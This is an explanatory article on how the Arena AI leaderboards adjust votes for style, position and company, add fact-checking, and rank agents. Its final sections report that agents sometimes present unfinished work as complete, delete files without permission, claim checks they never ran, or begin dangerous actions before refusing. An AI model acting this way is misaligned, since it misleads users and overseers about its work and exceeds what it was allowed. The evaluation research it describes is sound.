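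When the regression controlled for length, formatting, tone and emojis, Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and so did an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that was at the centre of a dispute that month. Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, rose. These changes reflect the older controls for length and formatting as well as the new ones for tone and emojis, so tone accounts for only part of them.

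Chen and colleagues planned to offer the tone adjustment in every category, but it does not seem to have become part of standard style control. LMArena's July 2025 dataset includes token and Markdown counts for style control but lists no field for tone. *RSI Arena*, which models its adjustment on the Arena's, also uses only the original four features.

### From an option to the default

At first, style control was an optional view beside the ordinary ranking. Swyx, one of the Latent Space hosts, told Angelopoulos and Chiang that he had expected it to become the default. Angelopoulos said the team was still considering the switch, but that it meant "introducing your opinion". When he suggested leaving the decision to the community, perhaps through a poll, Swyx replied that having no opinion was also an opinion.

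Both had a point, because length and formatting count as part of an answer's quality in the unadjusted ranking and as a distraction in the adjusted one. Li and colleagues had written that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Angelopoulos told the podcast that the same method could adjust for a model's cost or its number of parameters. The ranking would then show instead which models do well for their price or size, and few people would want that as the main ranking.

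According to *RSI Arena*, style control has been the default view since May 2025. The operators do not seem to have published a reason. LMArena relaunched its site that month, and the announcement mentions style control as a feature without calling it the default. An August 2025 entry in Arena's changelog supports the date, because it describes a return to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" as an exception for one leaderboard.

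If readers compare an old ranking with a new one in a different view, a model may seem to have risen or fallen when only the method has changed. LMArena's public ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes an example of the style-controlled ranking, so readers with some programming skill can refit the published votes with different features or with none.

In July 2025 LMArena reported that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time. This is somewhat reassuring for an adjustment applied by default, because it did not depend on the habits of the models that were popular in August 2024. But the coefficients could equally have stayed stable because voters still liked long answers for their own sake or because long answers still tended to be better.

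### The exception for search

The operators launched a leaderboard for models that search the web on 6 August 2025, and on 26 August they made scores without style control its default. According to Arena's changelog, style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and the team would keep the unadjusted scores while it studied the effects specific to search. The changelog records no return to style control for search as of late October 2026.

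Answers based on a web search often contain citations and extracts from several pages. Extra length may give the reader more sources to check, so a length deduction based on ordinary chat could penalise the most useful part of the answer.

The exception also raises a doubt about the main ranking, which applies the same style coefficients to every kind of prompt. Someone who wants a date or a spelling may find a long answer annoying, while someone learning to program may want every step. A single length coefficient averages over both, so it probably deducts too much for some prompts and too little for others. A ranking for one category can partly avoid this by using coefficients fitted to that category alone.

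### Position and company

In May 2026 the operators extended the regression again to correct for two biases. One favors the answer shown on the left, and the other favors models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies in a chat. Arena applies both corrections to its text, vision, search and document rankings, even though the search leaderboard does not adjust for style by default.

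Correcting for position is easier to defend than correcting for length. The site assigns each answer to the left or right, and this placement doesn't affect the answer's accuracy, so removing the effect of position can't take away credit for a good answer.

The case for the company term is less clear. A model may win because its tone matches the earlier replies or because it is better at continuing the conversation. Either could explain why Gemini models did better after answers from other Gemini models. The correction may remove some of this skill, but the advantage depends on which company's model the user chatted with first, so it doesn't belong in a general ranking. People who use one company's models throughout a conversation would still benefit from the advantage.

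## Do the votes reward style over substance?

Critics who say the Arena rewards style over substance usually claim that presentation sways voters, that voters miss factual errors, and that AI companies tune their models to take advantage of both. Each claim needs its own evidence, because voters could like long, friendly answers and still vote against those with mistakes, and they could miss mistakes even if no company tuned its models to exploit this.

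### How much style sways voters

The style coefficients show that longer answers tend to win. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which Gonzalez wrote with four Berkeley colleagues, measures a wider range of traits, called vibes. A vibe is any trait a person could notice that separates one model's answers from another's, such as how formal or friendly they are.

GPT-4o first reads small batches of answers from two models and proposes traits on which they differ. Two other language models then judge each pair of answers on each trait. They give 1 if the first model's answer shows more of the trait, −1 if less, and 0 if there is no difference or the trait doesn't apply. Each judges every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.

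The average of these scores measures how well a trait separates the models. If Llama is friendlier on 50 prompts out of 100, GPT-4 is friendlier on 20 and the other 30 are tied, the score for friendliness is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30. The researchers drop traits that score below 0.05, along with any on which the two judges barely agree. GPT-4o then looks at the pairs that the remaining traits don't distinguish and proposes new traits.

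Finally, the researchers used the traits to fit two logistic regressions, one to predict which model wrote an answer and the other to predict which answer the user preferred. On Arena conversations comparing Llama-3-70B with GPT-4, the first was correct 80% of the time and the second 61%.

Guessing would be right about half the time, so these traits help only a little in predicting votes. Not all of them are matters of style, either. Llama used more typographic emphasis and was funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but it also gave more examples and was more willing to give controversial answers. The other two commented more on ethics and limitations. A voter who prefers an answer with examples may be responding to its content.

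The paper states Gonzalez's position most clearly, though he shares it with his co-authors. They complain that most evaluations measure only correctness, and argue that the traits that matter depend on the task. A company might choose a friendly model for customer service and a more formal one for coding. On this view, a preference for a certain tone is useful information about users, and there is no general reason to remove it from a ranking.

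One of the paper's checks also shows the limits of comparing answers in this way. Some 200 annotators had earlier described how ChatGPT's answers differed from those of human experts. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, including ChatGPT's greater length and formality, but missed the annotators' observation that ChatGPT may make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the omission to a weakness in GPT-4o, which had proposed the traits. False facts are also harder to detect than a friendly tone because they can't be recognized from the wording alone.

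### Whether voters notice errors

Researchers have tested whether people favour style over substance by showing them machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. The annotators, a mix of crowd workers and experts, rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The researchers then asked for separate scores on several qualities instead of one overall verdict. This noticeably improved language models' judgements, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'. That suggests the crowd workers could not spot the errors, since people who had noticed them but cared more about fluency should have done better when they scored accuracy separately.

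The Arena's voters may do better because they write their own prompts and can sometimes check the answers, such as by running code. Chiang and colleagues tested real Arena votes in their 2024 paper by asking experts to rejudge battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models without knowing which model had written each answer. The experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Voters agreed with an expert 72% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

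That is a fairly good result for unpaid strangers, but the test was easy. GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its opponents, so the better answer was often obvious. Two leading models are both likely to give fluent, mostly correct answers, and one wrong detail may be the only important difference between them.

Surge AI was far more critical of the votes. Its staff reviewed 500 of them and disagreed with 52%. In one battle, the user asked about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer said that Dorothy speaks it when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly said that she speaks it when she arrives in Oz. In another, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area, 117 square inches compared with about 64. Surge AI thinks this answer won because it sounded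 more confident.

These two votes were plainly wrong, but we can't tell from two examples how often this happens. The 52% figure is hard to interpret because it depends on how the company picked the votes and whether it counted a tie as a disagreement, and because many prompts have no single best answer. Surge AI also has a commercial interest, since it sells evaluation services that compete with the Arena's and publishes its own rankings. One of these, *DAYJOB*, tests AI agents on 50 professional tax assignments and grades the work against a rubric instead of asking users which result they like.

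The best evidence on this question comes from Arena itself, which published a ranking on 14 July 2026 that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena explained that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy because checking claims by hand is slow. Its system takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions and fiction, and uses AI agents to check the claims on the web. The agents give each claim a probability of being true, which Arena calibrates against a set of claims with verified labels.

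The system then averages the probabilities for each answer. If the averages are t₁ on the left and t₂ on the right, the left answer's share of the factual win is

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t₁ − t₂)/T))

T is a constant that makes these results vary about as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, an answer averaging 0.95 would get about 0.82 of a win against one averaging 0.80. When only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties if its claims are true on the whole and loses if they are false. A model therefore never loses factual points by making no checkable claims.

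To combine the two kinds of result, Arena looks for the model scores that minimise

(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the fact-checks)

plus a small technical penalty. The default weight w is 25%. At 0% the ranking depends only on votes, and at 100% only on facts.

Arena checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 battles in ordinary chat and found that 87% were true. The average answer made five claims. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain none (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The real share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in the same answers, but voters must often be choosing between answers that contain at least one mistake.

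Models that did well with voters were only slightly more likely to do well on facts. Arena calls the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is a poor predictor of the other. As the weight on facts increased, OpenAI's and xAI's models held steady or rose, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply.

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points when factual accuracy counted for more, which means that a high Arena Score is poor evidence of accuracy. It does not mean that voters prefer errors. If two measures are weakly related, whatever comes top on one will usually do less well on the other, just as the best sprinters in a school are unlikely to be its best spellers.

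Padding can also raise a model's score on the fact-checks, because they average over claims and give each one equal weight. An answer that consists of one false claim scores close to zero. If the model adds nine true but trivial claims, the score rises to about 0.9, although the answer to the user's question is still wrong.

### Tuning a model to please voters

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced an Arena score of 1417 for it. The blogger and programmer Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, reported that Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He then added a correction, because the model on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. He had missed that Meta's announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version".

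The Arena's operators responded on 8 April with a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), saying Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and changed their policies for model providers. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers in these battles, with frequent emoticons.

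The public version did much worse. AiNews reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta said it had optimised the experimental version for "conversationality".

Meta's experimental version is the clearest known case of a company gaining rank by tuning a model for people's preferences. It came near the top, while the other version with the same name ranked far below it. The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from style, because Meta may have changed more than the tone and layout. Style control would have reduced the advantage if it had been the default view, since the experimental version fell when Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, formatting and tone.

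*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month and argued that the problem went beyond one model. Several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete with Meta's. Willison quotes the paper's finding that Meta tested 27 private variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. It objects that a few large companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best score.

One way a company can benefit from choosing the best of many scores is by picking the luckiest variant. Suppose it tests 27 equally good variants, each in 2,000 battles against opponents of the same strength. Each score would have a standard error of about 8 points, and the highest of the 27 would on average be about 16 points too high. That would correspond to a win rate of 52% instead of 50%, a small difference but enough to change the order of closely matched models.

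Arena's *Our response* says that this selection bias vanishes rapidly. Votes cast after the release played no part in the company's choice of variant, so they gradually correct a lucky score. But the company may also have learned which tone, length or layout voters like best. Later voters will probably like it too, so further voting won't remove that advantage.

The operators do not regard this kind of learning as cheating. They planned to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants before release. In the May 2025 post that relaunched the site, LMArena called it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. In Maverick's case, they objected that Meta had not been clear about which model it had entered.

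In October 2026 Arena described a way to tune image generators on 5 million Arena votes combined with scores from explicit rubrics. The method raised one model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's own text-to-image ranking. Training on votes is easier to defend for pictures than for answers about medicine or law, because someone who asks for a picture can see most of what matters about it.

A developer can win votes by training a model to build software that works better, as well as by making its answers more charming. In November Arena reported on a model whose training reward came only from AI agents trying out the applications it had built. The model gained 50 Arena points, equivalent to winning about 57% of battles against its earlier version.

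### Whether presentation should count

The case for leaving style in the score is that people have to read the answers. A correct explanation may be less useful in one unbroken block of text than in clear steps, and a user who prefers the steps is not making a mistake. Arena makes this argument in its post on factuality, writing that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do". It adds that stylish answers that hide errors are the deeper worry, and that measuring errors directly is better than treating style as a sign of them.

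That seems right as a matter of method, because fact-checking lowers an answer's score only for claims that are probably false and doesn't penalize useful detail. But it can't replace style control entirely, because a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with an accurate answer that is padded or that flatters a user whose plan is bad.

The fact-checked ranking is also easy to miss. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), readers must open the filters and choose "Factuality" from a list of corrections. The ranking that most people see still adjusts for length and formatting but not for factual accuracy. Arena could make the combined version its default, but it would then have to defend a particular weight. At 25%, factual accuracy counts a third as much as votes, and nothing in the data shows that this is the right ratio.

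Arena has a commercial stake in these choices because, like Surge AI, it sells the kind of measurement it recommends. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Companies that buy evaluations may want to know what users like, what is true, or both, so it is not obvious which choices would earn Arena more.

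Replacing the voters with language models would not settle the question either. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people did. Checking a single claim against the web is a narrower task for a model than choosing the better answer, and probably leaves less room for this bias.

### Scoring what agents do

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, make the problem of hidden errors worse. A user may see a finished spreadsheet and a cheerful summary without seeing the steps that produced them. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models by what happens in real working sessions and does not ask users to compare two answers. Its first version averaged five signals:

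- Confirmed success: whether the user marks the task as a success or a failure.
- Praise and complaint: whether the user's messages contain more of one or the other.
- Steerability: whether the user accepts the agent's attempt to correct a mistake.
- Bash recovery: how many further commands the agent needs after one of its own has failed.
- Tool hallucination: whether the agent tries to use a tool that does not exist.

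The site randomly assigns a model to each session. If users confirmed success in 70% of one model's sessions and the average across all models was 62%, that model's effect on the rate of confirmed success would be 8 percentage points. Because assignment is random, the difference can't come from one model attracting easier tasks or more forgiving users, but it doesn't show why users were satisfied.

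Three of the five signals still depend on the user's reaction, so an agent that makes a good impression could do well on them. Arena found in its own data that agents sometimes left part of a task undone and presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believed such an agent might well press the approve button. Failed commands and invented tools are harder for an agent to hide because the computer records them. Arena revised the signals in November 2026, when it introduced the Agent Arena Index.

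The Alignment Index, which Arena launched on 8 October 2026, is a more direct test for behaviour that a satisfied user might never notice. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the top scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks that they had not made. In a vote between two answers, falsely claiming to have checked something would probably help a model.

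A third ranking, published on 3 December, uses no votes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), reports that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to 15 models with downloadable weights, five times per model, in a sandbox cut off from the internet. Other AI models graded the results. On average the models complied in about 15% of runs, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. In 29.5% of cases a model eventually refused but had already begun to act, so someone who read only its final message would have thought it had behaved safely.
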